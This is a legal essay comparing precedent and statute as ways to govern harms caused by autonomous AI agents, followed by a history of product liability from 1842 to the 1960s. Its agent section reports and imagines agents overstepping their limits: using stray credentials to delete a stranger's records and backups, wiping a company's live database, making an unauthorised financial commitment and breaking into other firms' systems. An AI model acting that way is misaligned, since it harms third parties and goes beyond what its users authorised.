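# Judge-made precedent versus statute as a route to governing harms by autonomous AI agents

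## Precedent, statute and the two legal traditions

Tort law lets a person who suffers harm make somebody else pay for it, even without a contract between them, as when a pedestrian sues a driver. Most of its rules developed around people and the machines they operate. They fit autonomous AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and take actions no person specifically chose, awkwardly and need adjusting. Judges can adjust them through precedent, a court decision that later courts follow, and legislatures can do it by statute. Both routes are in use in 2026. American courts are hearing suits over chatbots, and a European directive that treats software as a product takes effect on 9 December. The main question here is which route adapts better. A second question, often confused with the first, is whether common-law countries (England and its former colonies, whose law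 rests on court decisions) cope better than civil-law countries, which follow the continental European tradition of written codes.

### What a claimant has to show

Suppose a bakery's delivery van hits a pedestrian at a crossing and breaks her leg while the driver is reading a message. Her natural claim is in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. She has to establish that the driver owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered damage of a kind the courts compensate. The duty is easy to establish because drivers owe one to other road users, and the driver breached it because a reasonable driver watches the road.

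*AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that causation in English law requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct and that it was a reasonably foreseeable result of that conduct. A defendant can also argue that an unconnected event broke the chain of causation.

If the driver had been alert but the brakes had failed because of a badly cast part, nobody in the van would have been careless, and perhaps nobody at the factory either. The pedestrian could still claim from the manufacturer under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. She would have to prove a defect, meaning a shortfall in the product's safety, instead of a breach, and she would still have to prove damage and causation.

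If the careless driver has no money, the bakery still pays, because an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. It pays even if it hired and trained him impeccably. But the bakery is vicariously liable only if the driver himself committed a tort, and usually not if he had taken the van on a private errand.

The van may also have brought down a power line, costing a café a day's takings. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property. English and American courts usually refuse to compensate it because they worry that a single mistake could otherwise lead to unlimited claims.

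### How a court makes a rule, and how a legislature does

If the highest court in a common-law system holds that a bakery must pay when its driver causes an accident on a short detour to buy lunch, lower courts must treat the next lunch detour the same way. They must follow the reasoning the court needed to reach its result, but not every remark in the judgment. If a later driver had gone forty miles to see his sister, the judge could distinguish the precedent, that is, find that the facts differ in a way that matters. The rule would still stand, but it would cover fewer cases. Only the court that made the rule, if its own practice allows, or a court above it can overrule it.

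This way of working has two limits. A court cannot choose its subject, because it must wait for somebody to be hurt, sue, decline to settle and usually appeal. The ruling also normally applies to the events that gave rise to it, so the losing party learns the rule after acting.

In civil-law countries, a single judgment does not formally bind later courts, but a consistent line of judgments carries great weight, and lawyers rely on it when advising clients.

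Unlike a precedent, a statute starts as a general text and does not depend on a particular victim. Officials or an advisory body study the problem, consult and draft, and the legislature then amends and votes. The law takes effect on a set date and ordinarily covers only later events. Britain is partway through this process. The Law Commission published terms of reference for a review of product liability in December 2025. According to its *Product liability* project page, consultation runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027 and the final report should follow in late 2027, so Parliament would not have recommendations to consider before then.

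Courts still have to interpret a statute after it is enacted. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is under review, a product is defective when it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. Almost forty years later, the Law Commission reports that it is still uncertain what courts should weigh when applying that test, and that there are few reported cases. Too few people have litigated the test for judges to settle what it means.

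### Tradition and lawmaker are separate questions

It is tempting to equate common law with judges and civil law with legislatures. The history of liability does not bear that out.

| | Judges made the rule | A legislature made the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Common-law country** | Britain, 1932: the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes care to consumers who have no contract with it | Britain, 1987: Parliament made producers strictly liable for defective products |
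| **Civil-law country** | France, 1896 to 1930: the Court of Cassation built a liability for things in one's keeping out of a phrase in the 1804 code | Germany, 1989: the federal parliament made producers strictly liable for defective products |

Both legal traditions offer examples of judge-made law and of statute, which makes some useful comparisons possible. The British Act of 1987 and the German Act of 1989 both implement the 1985 European directive, which bound member states to a result but left each to pass its own statute. Comparing the two Acts varies the tradition while holding the type of lawmaker roughly constant. Comparing the House of Lords' ruling with Parliament's Act varies the lawmaker within one tradition, though the two are half a century apart.

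The two legal traditions are less distinct than they look. French judges presented their rule as an interpretation of the code, though it takes a generous reading to find it there. And statutes in common-law countries often settle one point and leave the rest to the courts. California's AB 316 is a recent example. As Yao (2026) describes it in *Acting with AI*, the law stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a defence in its own right. It leaves judges and juries to allocate responsibility between user and developer.

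### Four features of agents that strain the rules

In a hypothetical case, a small architecture practice asks an AI agent to cut its cloud storage bill. A software company built the agent on a larger developer's model. In old project folders, the agent finds a password that an IT contractor left there years ago. The password opens the storage account of a physiotherapist, another of the contractor's customers. The agent mistakes the files for abandoned duplicates and deletes eleven years of patient records, along with the backups. The physiotherapist has never heard of the architects, the software company or the developer.

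Most of this has already happened. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how, in April 2026, a coding agent hit a credential problem at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). PocketOS was using the tool that did the damage, but the physiotherapist is a stranger to everyone involved and has only tort to rely on.

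Her first difficulty is that nobody chose or foresaw the deletion. The architects wanted a smaller bill, and the developer had never heard of either party. On one view, that defeats a negligence claim against the user. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after one prompt, and the user cannot anticipate them all. The Law Commission's 2025 paper, however, gives the example of a thoroughly tested household robot that injures an infant for reasons nobody can discover. It observes that a very small risk can still be foreseeable, and that the exact mechanism need not be. By that reasoning, wrongful deletion is a foreseeable kind of accident for any agent with the power to delete. This seems right, but a negligence claim still fails if everyone took all reasonable precautions, because then nobody breached a duty.

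An employer is not vicariously liable for an AI agent that does an employee's work, because the agent has no legal personality and so cannot commit a tort. The law firm HSF Kramer, in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*, reports that a group of English legal experts reached the same conclusion, with the qualification that an employer can be liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. So the physiotherapist might do better to look for the person at the practice who gave the agent its permissions. Yao would go further and have courts borrow the rule about drivers on private errands and ask at what point the agent left the task its user had authorised.

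There may also be many firms between the model and the victim. The Law Commission's paper lists seven steps in an AI supply chain, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished system, and a different company, possibly in a different country, may carry out each one. The paper calls the duties each company owes "presently unclear". Courts have long known how to divide damages among several wrongdoers, but Yao argues that they lack a principled way to determine each one's share when the harm emerged from a long exchange between a person and a machine.

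To prove causation, the physiotherapist needs to know what the agent did and why, but the software company and the developer probably hold most of the evidence. The Law Commission warns that firms may protect the technical detail as trade secrets and that expert analysis is expensive. A judge can order disclosure, which in principle solves the problem of secrecy. Opacity is harder to overcome, because even the engineers who built a model often cannot explain a particular output. Yao proposes using the log of instructions and tool calls as the main evidence, rather than the model's internals. The log would record the agent using the contractor's password, but it would be weaker evidence of whether better training would have prevented this, which is the kind of question a claim against the developer depends on.

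Finally, the loss is often only financial. In the invented case, nobody is hurt and no computer is broken, but the physiotherapist pays to reconstruct her records and loses weeks of appointments. The law is unsettled on whether wiping files counts as damage to property. If it does not, she has suffered pure economic loss, like the café. Yao gives the real example of a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos and woke to find it had agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs.

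Strict liability under the 1987 Act does not help her. The Act covers personal injury and certain property damage, and applies to AI only inside a tangible product, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The agent was a download, so her claim falls outside the Act on that ground too. The Law Commission provisionally proposes to close both gaps by adding software to the definition of a product and allowing compensation for destroyed data.

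### Three measures

Comparing judges with legislatures needs a yardstick, and three measures will serve for every episode from 1842 to the present.

Speed is the number of years from the first refused claim or known harm to a general rule in force. In 1842 an English court rejected an injured coach driver's claim because he had no contract with the man responsible for the coach. The House of Lords ended that bar in 1932, so the courts took ninety years. A single trial victory or settlement does not count as a general rule because it binds only the parties, and a statute counts only once it takes effect. The Law Commission first reported on defective products in 1977 and the Act followed in 1987, but counting from the report would understate the delay, because defective products had been injuring people for much longer.

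Predictability is how well lawyers could tell the outcome in advance and whether courts agreed with one another. It does not measure fairness, since a rule that rejects every victim's claim is very predictable.

For AI agents in England, predictability currently depends more on expert opinion than on court decisions. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the expert group that gave the view on vicarious liability, published a final statement concluding that existing English law can largely handle harm from AI. Its earlier statements on digital assets have influenced courts, but its statements are not binding, and few AI disputes have yet reached judgment, as Whittaker notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* The Law Gazette reports that the taskforce still expects "liability gaps" over proof of causation. The position elsewhere is no clearer. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent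 hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear legal answer as to who should pay after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026.

A rule has reach if courts could apply it to new technology without anyone rewriting it, whether or not the claimant won. Negligence ought to have good reach because its central question, what a reasonable person would have done, is not specific to any technology. Ramakrishnan defends negligence on roughly that ground as the main basis of liability for developers of general-purpose AI models, though most of the literature prefers other regimes. The 1987 Act has less reach. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for the current review, calls the Act "no longer fit for purpose" and gives AI as one of the reasons.

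Statutes as well as judge-made rules can reach new kinds of harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) comes close to denying this, arguing that harms from AI call for adapting tort doctrine rather than new legislation, at least where the harm can fairly be traced to a human act or omission. The physiotherapist's case may fall just outside that condition. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, likewise points to tort law's record of adjusting to industrial machinery, the car and the internet. But one of Lior's examples is workers' compensation, which pays injured employees without proof of fault and was largely created by legislatures. Parliament introduced it in Britain in 1897, after decades in which judges had made it very hard for injured workers to sue their employers.

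## How English and American courts ended the privity rule, 1842-1932

For most of the nineteenth century, a person injured by a badly made product could usually sue only the seller he had bought it from, because of privity of contract, the rule that only the parties to a contract can sue on it. Judges created this barrier for injured strangers and later removed it, with very little help from legislatures.

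### The coach driver

Winterbottom drove the mail coach between Hartford, in Cheshire, and Holyhead. On 8 August 1840 the coach broke down because of hidden defects and threw him from his seat, laming him for life. Wright had contracted with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it safe. Winterbottom worked for a separate firm that had contracted to supply the horses. English law then gave a servant almost no claim against his master for an accident at work. Winterbottom's counsel also accepted that his client could not sue the Postmaster-General, so Wright was the only party left to sue.

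In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), four judges of the Court of Exchequer dismissed a coach driver's claim without hearing evidence, because they thought it would fail even if everything he alleged were true. They worried mainly that allowing it would lead to claims without limit. Wright's counsel argued that every victim of a recent railway accident at Versailles would then be able to sue the maker of the defective axle. Lord Abinger, the senior judge, agreed that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and passer-by, and he foresaw "an infinity of actions". He also thought it unjust to reopen the affairs of a contractor who had satisfied his customer and settled his accounts. Baron Alderson said that if the courts went one step beyond the contracting parties, they would have no reason not to go fifty. He added that the driver could have made himself a party to the contract, though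 this was hardly practical for a coachman.

Winterbottom had based his claim on Wright's promise to the Postmaster-General and had not alleged that Wright owed him any care apart from that promise, so the judges needed to decide only that a stranger to a contract cannot enforce it. Benjamin Cardozo (1916), in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, noted that Wright had not even built the coach. For about seventy years, though, most judges followed Abinger's fears and read the case more broadly, to mean that a manufacturer owes care only to its own customer.

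### Poison, boilers and coffee urns

New York's highest court made a large exception to the privity rule ten years after Winterbottom lost. Winchester, a dealer in vegetable extracts, had sold a jar of belladonna, a deadly poison, under a label for dandelion, a harmless medicine. The jar passed to a druggist in New York City, then to a doctor with a shop upstate, and finally to the husband of Mary Ann Thomas. She took some, had spasms, became deranged, and for a time seemed likely to die. A jury awarded $800 in 1849, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Thomas v. Winchester, 1852*.

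In *Thomas v Winchester* (1852), Winchester appealed on the ground that he had dealt only with the city druggist who bought his mislabelled poison. Chief Judge Ruggles accepted the privity rule but made an exception to it. Under the rule, if a careless builder sells a wagon, the buyer resells it, and it overturns under a man who has hired it, that man has no claim against the builder. Nor does a rider have a claim against a smith if he is thrown because the smith badly shod somebody else's horse. But Ruggles thought that a bad wagon did not put life in imminent danger, whereas mislabelled poison almost certainly would. Because Winchester had sold to a dealer, who would not take the poison himself, the harm was likely to fall on a stranger. Ruggles therefore held that Winchester's duty of care arose from the danger, not from the sale.

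Later courts had to decide what else counted as imminently dangerous. The table lists some of their answers, taken from Cardozo's review of earlier cases and from those by the House of Lords judges in *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932).

| Year | Place | What caused the injury | Did the stranger have a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | New York | Poison labelled as medicine | Yes |
| 1869 | England | Hair wash | Yes |
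| 1870 | New York | Balance wheel on a circular saw | No |
| 1873 | New York | Exploding steam boiler | No |
| 1882 | New York | Painters' scaffold | Yes |
| 1908 | New York | Exploding bottle of aerated water | Yes |
| 1909 | New York | Exploding coffee urn | Yes |
| 1913 | England | Bursting bottle of ginger beer | No |

It is hard to find a property that the urn has and the boiler lacks. In *Losee v Clute*, the boiler case, the court rejected the claim because the risk was too remote, and Cardozo later stressed that the buyer had tested the boiler himself. In *Devlin v Smith*, the scaffold case, the court allowed the claim because the contractor had built the scaffold for workmen to stand on and knew that it would be a trap if he built it badly. Both explanations are sensible, but they concern who would use the thing and who would check it, not whether it belongs to a dangerous class.

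"Dangerous" could describe a thing that is dangerous even when well made, like a loaded gun, or one that is dangerous only when badly built, like a scaffold. The first meaning would have excluded the scaffold and the urn from the exception, and the second would have extended it to nearly everything, leaving little of the rule. Ruggles's own case did not fit neatly into either category, since belladonna is a poison but the label made this jar dangerous. In 1922 Lord Justice Scrutton, an English appeal judge, compared the harmless-looking thing with a hidden defect to "a wolf in sheep's clothing instead of an obvious wolf" and remarked that it seemed more dangerous than a thing dangerous in itself.

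Trial judges still had to apply the distinction. In *Wilson v. Williams* (1909), a New York judge found it "a close case" whether a patent medicine sold as Kascara Kathartics was a harmful drug of the kind Ruggles had in mind. Judge Sanborn, of a federal appeals court in the Midwest, had tried to clarify the law in *Huset v. J.I. Case* (1903), a claim by a man whose leg was crushed by a threshing machine. Sanborn restated the general rule that makers owe nothing to people with whom they have no contract, listed three exceptions, and let the claim proceed because the man alleged that the maker had known of the defect. But he admitted that he could not reconcile his view with the scaffold case.

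Edward Levi, a Chicago law professor, made this run of cases his main illustration in *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning* (1949). In his account, judges reason by example. A judge notices that a new case resembles an old one, states the rule of the old case, and applies it to the new one. Since the later judge decides which resemblances matter, the rule changes as judges apply it. Judges compare cases until they settle on a word for a category, sort later cases in and out of it, and drop the word when it no longer explains the results. "Inherently dangerous" went through all of these stages between 1852 and 1916. Levi saw this breakdown as the way case law adapts to changed conditions while everyone involved can say they are following precedent. His theory fits the New York cases well, though it explains how the category broke down better than why this took sixty years.

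### The wooden wheel

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer in Schenectady. He was driving it at eight miles an hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled, the car collapsed and he was thrown out. Buick had bought the wheel from the Imperial Wheel Company, a reputable firm that had supplied it with 80,000 wheels without a known failure of this kind. Buick had not tested the wheel, and a reasonable inspection could have revealed the bad wood.

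Without saying that he was overruling any earlier case, Cardozo held that Buick owed MacPherson a duty of care. He began with the poisoned medicine case and restated its principle as a duty to take care to avoid dangers that a seller can foresee. He set aside Ruggles's examples, remarking that courts might now reject some of them. He then read the opposing cases narrowly. In the saw case, he noted, the wheel had lasted five years, and the buyer had known of the defect and wanted something cheap. The boiler case, he wrote, "must be confined to its special facts". He used the scaffold and the coffee urn, neither of which is normally thought of as an instrument of destruction, to show that the court had already gone beyond poisons and explosives. If those decisions had extended the exception, he wrote, the court was committed to the extension.

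That left Cardozo free to redefine the category. A thing is dangerous, he said, if it is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb if made carelessly. If the maker also knows that people other than the buyer will use it without fresh tests, he must make it carefully, even if he has no contract with them. The car met each condition. Buick had designed it for fifty miles an hour, it had three seats, and Buick had sold it to a dealer, the one person almost certain not to drive it. Cardozo acknowledged that he was moving the source of the duty from contract to the general law: "We have put its source in the law."

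In MacPherson v. Buick (1916), Judge Cardozo limited the manufacturer's duty to dangers that were probable, not merely possible. He left open whether an injured driver could sue the maker of a component, a question that has come back for companies that train AI models other firms build into their products.

Chief Judge Willard Bartlett, the only dissenter, did not accept that the decision continued earlier law. He pointed out that at eight miles an hour a rotten wheel was no more dangerous on a car than on a carriage, and that everybody agreed a carriage passenger had no claim. He thought the legislature should change the law if it was out of date. Bartlett knew the exception well, having written the 1908 opinion about the bottle of aerated water, and he was probably right about what New York judges had said before 1916. *How a Broken Wheel Led to the Birth of Modern Product-Liability Law*,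 in *Columbia Magazine*, recounts that Karl Llewellyn, a legal scholar at Columbia, thought the facts alone made the result unfair to Buick. The wheelmaker's paint hid the wood, and MacPherson had been hauling heavy stones in the car for a year. Llewellyn nevertheless admired the decision as a rule for an economy of mass production.

### One motorist, two answers

While MacPherson's case was moving through the state courts, another New York driver was suing over a wheel that had failed. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of New York in *Johnson v. Cadillac Motor Car Co* (1912), Johnson was a liveryman who bought a Cadillac from a dealer for his business. On 31 July 1909 the right front wheel, which had rotten spokes, gave way at between 12 and 15 miles an hour, and the car rolled on top of him. The accident tore his ear, paralysed part of his face, damaged his sight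 and left him permanently unable to run a business. He sued in a New York state court, but the case moved to the federal courts, which hear disputes between citizens of different states.

A jury awarded Johnson $8,000, but the federal appeals court for the region overturned the award by two votes to one in *Cadillac Motor Car Co. v. Johnson* (1915). Judge Ward put cars in the same class as tables, chairs and pictures hung on walls, which are dangerous only if somebody makes or installs them badly. Judge Coxe dissented, writing that rules for stagecoaches and farm implements had become archaic for a machine that could go fifty miles an hour.

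The case went back for a second trial, at which both sides relied on the evidence from the first. The judge found that Cadillac had been negligent and that Johnson's damages were $10,000, but dismissed the claim because the appeals court had already ruled on the law. By the time Johnson appealed, Cardozo had decided MacPherson's case and two of the three federal judges had retired. In *Johnson v. Cadillac Motor Car Co* (1919), Judge Rogers held that the court had made a serious mistake in 1915. The court now likened a car with rotten spokes to rotten food or a poisonous drug. Ward, still on the bench, objected that a court should not give the same parties two different answers on the same record.

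Johnson waited ten years for the second ruling, though neither his evidence nor his pleadings had changed. The worse problem for anyone advising a carmaker was that state and federal courts could give opposite answers at the same time, because federal judges did not then have to follow a state's judge-made law. When Ward ruled against Johnson in 1915, he mentioned that an intermediate New York court had already upheld MacPherson's verdict, but he declined to follow that decision. Two drivers with the same kind of wheel on the same New York road could therefore win or lose depending on whether the manufacturer was based in another state and could move the case to federal court.

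Cardozo's ruling did not settle the law, even in New York. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (Van Detta, 2026) argues that the state's intermediate appeal courts slowed its progress, perhaps partly because Cardozo had presented a large change as a small one. The ruling did not bind courts in other states. Massachusetts kept the privity rule until 1946, when its highest court held in *Carter v Yardley*, a case about perfume that burned a customer, that the exceptions had left nothing of the rule. Mississippi kept it until 1966. By then American judges were moving to strict liability, and Mississippi's court adopted that in the judgment that ended the rule, *State Stove v Hodges*.

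### The snail

A Scottish case ended the English rule. On 26 August 1928, a friend bought May Donoghue a ginger beer at a café in Paisley. The bottle was made of dark glass, and Donoghue said that after she had drunk some of the ginger beer, a decomposed snail floated out with the rest. She claimed £500 from the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for shock and gastroenteritis. Since she had bought nothing, she had no contract even with the café. The Scottish appeal court had just rejected similar claims about mice in ginger beer, and it rejected hers too. She appealed to the House of Lords as a pauper. Both sides agreed that Scots and English law were the same on the point. The judges assumed her account was true in order to decide the law, and the parties settled before any court had tested it.

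Lord Atkin, in the majority of a three-to-two decision, complained that English judges had concentrated on classifying duties by type of property and defendant. A claimant whose case fit no existing class lost. He thought the classes must share a common element, which he identified as the duty not to injure one's neighbour. In law, a person's neighbours are those whom his conduct affects so closely and directly that he ought to have them in mind when he acts. He must take reasonable care to avoid conduct that he can reasonably foresee is likely to injure them.

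Atkin then went through the old cases one at a time. He said that only the actual decision in each should carry authority, not the sweeping remarks around it. He considered *Winterbottom* correct but irrelevant, because the driver had relied only on a contract. He called the distinction between dangerous and other things "an unnatural one" for deciding whether a duty exists. He also found support in American law and praised Cardozo's judgment. The rule he proposed was narrower than the neighbour principle. Under it, a manufacturer owes a duty of care to consumers whose goods reach them as they left the factory, with no reasonable chance for anyone to examine them on the way. Atkin was not sure that this covered MacPherson's car, since a dealer might have inspected it.

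Lord Buckmaster accepted that judges could apply common law principles to new conditions but not that they could add to them, however deserving the claimant. He returned to Alderson's 1842 argument against extending liability ("If one step, why not fifty?") and asked why a duty that applied to ginger beer would not also apply to a builder whose ceiling fell on the occupier. Lord Tomlin agreed that it was logically impossible to stop at food, and repeated the warning about the Versailles axle. The dissenters correctly predicted that the duty would spread, though they may have been wrong to assume that their colleagues would find the consequences absurd. Within a few years an English court had applied it to a reconditioned car that lost a wheel, and the Privy Council, hearing an appeal from Australia, had applied it to underwear.

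### What the slow route cost

New York ended the privity rule in forty-six years, counting from the saw case of 1870, while the English courts took ninety. The last American state did not follow until 1966. The delay was shorter for cars, since Americans began buying them in the late 1890s and New York had a rule protecting their drivers by 1916.

Predictability was worst in the middle of the period. The privity rule of 1842 was clear, since an injured person who had no contract with the defendant lost. Courts then made exceptions, and by 1918 a student writing in the *Harvard Law Review*, whom Van Detta quotes, thought them so numerous that they "might be said to be the rule itself". Buick had taken the uncertainty seriously enough to send a lawyer from Detroit and call expert witnesses from across the industry. Once judges dropped the category of inherently dangerous products, lawyers no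 longer had to argue about whether a coffee urn belonged in it alongside a gun, though they still had to argue about what was reasonable.

The privity rule extended easily to new technology, so reach alone does not make a rule good. Ward applied a rule about coaches to a Cadillac, and a disabled man got nothing. The exception for dangerous things extended poorly, because courts had to decide again for each new machine whether it counted as dangerous. Under the rule that replaced privity, courts consider what a careful maker would have foreseen, and they have applied that test to products that neither Cardozo nor Atkin could have imagined. The new rule did not cover every kind of loss. In 1931 Cardozo himself refused to let a lender sue accountants who had carelessly certified a company's books, for fear of unlimited liability. Abinger's worry about an infinity of actions thus continued to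 limit claims for purely financial loss, which many victims of AI agents will suffer.

Some lawyers defend the slow route by arguing that decades of small decisions test a rule before everybody has to live under it. Cardozo's opinion is good evidence for this. He took his point about known users from the scaffold case and his point about later tests from the boiler case, and the resulting duty has lasted more than a century. The English record supports the argument much less. In *Heaven v Pender* (1883), the judge William Brett wrote that anyone who supplies goods for another's use owes care if a person of ordinary sense would see that carelessness would endanger the user. His two colleagues declined to join him. Atkin's 1932 version added that the relationship must be close, but Brett and another judge had already stated that limit by 1893. The English courts therefore had the whole 1932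 rule in their own reports for thirty-nine years before they used it.

Between 1842 and 1932, English courts turned away a van driver whose wheel came off, the user of a brazing lamp that burst, and a man whose ginger beer bottle exploded. In the last two cases, juries had found that the manufacturers ought to have discovered the defect. Nobody knows how many others followed a lawyer's advice not to sue. The feared damage to trade did not occur. Annual American car production roughly tripled between 1916 and 1929, although Buick had argued that liability would interfere with the commerce of the world.

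Bartlett would have waited for the legislature, which might have taken a long time to act. When Parliament codified the law of sale in 1893, it gave buyers promises of quality but gave nothing to other people who used the goods. In this period, slow judges were therefore better than the alternative, which was no remedy at all. That gives much less reason to think the delay improved the rule, at least in England, where most of the delay came after the rule had been written down.

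## Strict liability for products in the United States, 1944-1998

After *MacPherson*, an American hurt by a badly made product could sue a manufacturer he had never dealt with, but he still had to prove carelessness. Between 1944 and the mid-1970s, judges dropped that requirement and asked instead whether the product had a defect. They took much longer to agree on what a defect was. Legislatures passed laws mainly to limit what the courts had done.

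### The exploding bottle

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola from a case to the restaurant's refrigerator when the fourth exploded in her hand. The glass cut through blood vessels, nerves and muscles. Workers' compensation paid her $42.60, which did not cover her medical bills and lost wages (Geistfeld 2003, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*). She sued the company that had filled the bottle, and a jury awarded her $2,900. She could not show what had gone wrong, because another employee had thrown the pieces away.

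In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944), the California Supreme Court upheld the award against the bottler under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which allows a jury to infer carelessness from an accident if the defendant controlled what caused it and such accidents rarely happen when people take care. An engineer had testified that the bottle manufacturer tested about one new bottle in 600 at nine times the normal pressure, and that these tests were almost infallible. The bottler did not repeat them on used bottles. The majority reasoned that careful work would have prevented either an overfilled bottle or a flawed one. The bottler had good evidence of its precautions, but the jury was free to discount it.

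Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but he wanted the court to hold manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they had been careless. He gave four main reasons. Manufacturers can foresee hazards and stop them recurring, while the public cannot, so making manufacturers pay will prevent more accidents. The cost of an accident may ruin the victim, but the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the premium over all its customers. Traynor also thought negligence was becoming a fiction, because a waitress cannot contradict a bottler's engineers about how their plant works, and a jury that finds for her despite their evidence is in effect imposing strict liability. Finally, mass production had left most buyers unable to judge goods for themselves. They relied on advertising and trademarks, and Traynor thought a manufacturer that encouraged this trust should be liable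 for defects.

He also drew on statute. California's legislature had made it a crime to sell contaminated food, even if the seller had taken every care, and he saw no reason to treat other dangerous goods differently. He pointed out that a shop was already liable to its customers for unsafe goods without proof of fault. The shop could then recover from its supplier, and the supplier from the manufacturer, so letting customers sue the manufacturer directly would avoid much litigation.

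The insurance argument is the weakest of the four, because it would justify making a knife manufacturer pay for every cut finger. Traynor avoided that result by limiting liability to normal use and to faults already in the product when it reached the market. Liability therefore depended heavily on the meaning of "defect", which he did not need to define in 1944 because a bottle that explodes in a waitress's hand is obviously defective.

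### A Plymouth and a lathe

No other judge joined Traynor's opinion, and the next important step came in New Jersey, through contract law. In May 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth. Less than two weeks later, his wife Helen was driving it when the steering failed and the car veered into a brick wall. The crash wrecked the front of the car, so nobody could establish what had broken, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claims. That left the Henningsens with a claim for breach of the implied warranty, a promise, which the law reads into a sale, that the goods are fit for ordinary use.

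In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld verdicts against both the dealer and the manufacturer, Chrysler, although Helen Henningsen had not bought the car herself. The small print on the back of her husband's contract excluded every warranty except a promise to replace defective parts for ninety days or 4,000 miles. The other big American carmakers used the same form, so a buyer could not get better terms elsewhere. According to Odgers's *Sales*, a note written soon afterwards, the court held the exclusion void because it offended public policy, and extended the warranty to the buyer's family and anyone else using the car with his consent. Feinman and Edwards (2024), in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc. (1960)*, credit the case with setting off a drastic change in a short time.

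Warranty was still an awkward basis for accident claims, because its rules came from commerce between merchants. William Greenman faced this problem when he sued over an injury from a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him in 1955. A piece of wood he was turning had flown out of the machine and hit him on the forehead. His experts blamed set screws too weak to hold the parts together against ordinary vibration, and a jury awarded him $65,000. The manufacturer appealed because California's sales statute required a buyer to give prompt notice of a broken warranty, and Greenman had waited ten and a half months.

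In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963), Traynor, now writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court, held that the notice rule did not apply between a consumer and a manufacturer who had never dealt with each other. That was enough to reject the manufacturer's argument, but he went further and wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it markets an article knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. Greenman had been able to prove an express warranty only because he had read the brochure, and Traynor thought someone who had relied on the machine's appearance alone should be no worse off. He referred readers to earlier cases and his own opinion in *Escola* for the reasons behind the rule.

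The court had in effect bypassed California's statutory sales rules, which Traynor treated as sound for merchants but irrelevant to injuries. The legislature had not voted for strict liability in tort, but it could have reversed the ruling at any time and did not.

### Section 402A

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes Restatements, which summarise American case law and may be adopted by courts. William Prosser, a law professor and the leading writer on tort, was in charge of the second Restatement of tort law. *The Original Understanding of Strict Products Liability* (Pushaw, 2025) traces how its drafts on products broadened. In 1961 and 1962 Prosser proposed strict liability only for food and for products in intimate contact with the body. The version that the Institute approved in 1964 and published in 1965, section 402A, covered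 any product. It makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care and had no contract with the victim.

Prosser cited forty cases to show that the law was already moving this way. George Priest, a Yale law professor, checked them two decades later and found that only three clearly supported strict liability and five more possibly did. In the other thirty-two, courts had merely relaxed the privity rule and then relied on warranty or negligence, so the Restatement went well beyond the law it was meant to summarise.

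Courts quickly adopted it anyway. Priest counts fourteen states that accepted strict liability within three years and about three times as many within a decade; Pushaw counts forty-one within a decade. A few legislatures, including Maine's and South Carolina's, wrote the section into statute, but in most states a court made the change. Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan, North Carolina and Virginia did not adopt it, but according to Kyle Graham's history of the period, these five gave injured people more protection by loosening warranty law instead.

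Historians disagree about why courts adopted strict liability so fast. Priest credits professors. From the 1930s Fleming James argued that businesses could spread the cost of accidents, Friedrich Kessler attacked the one-sided contracts they imposed on consumers, and Prosser turned these ideas into a rule that judges could use. Graham puts more weight on the lawyers who brought the cases. A growing number of injury lawyers shared information about experts and tactics, and a long run of exploding-bottle suits had shown judges how poorly negligence worked when the main evidence was a shattered bottle. Pushaw sides with Priest because sympathy for consumers had been building since the New Deal and so cannot explain a sudden change in the 1960s. That is a fair point about timing, but the bottle suits help to explain why the professors' theory seemed like common sense to state judges, few of whom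 were radicals.

State courts adopted strict liability by imitating one another. *Social Network Analysis and the Diffusion of the Strict Liability Rule* (2012), a statistical study of the years 1963 to 1987, found that they tended to follow courts in the same federal judicial region, and that this mattered more than economic or political conditions.

### What counts as a defect

Escola's bottle differed from the others on the line. This is a manufacturing defect, meaning that the product is not what its manufacturer intended, and it is easy to recognise by comparing the product with others of its kind. A design defect is present in every unit because the plan itself is unsafe, as in the California Supreme Court's example of an earthmoving machine sold without rear-view mirrors. A product has a warning defect when it lacks adequate instructions or cautions, as with a telescope whose leaflet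 did not properly explain how to fit the filter for looking at the sun.

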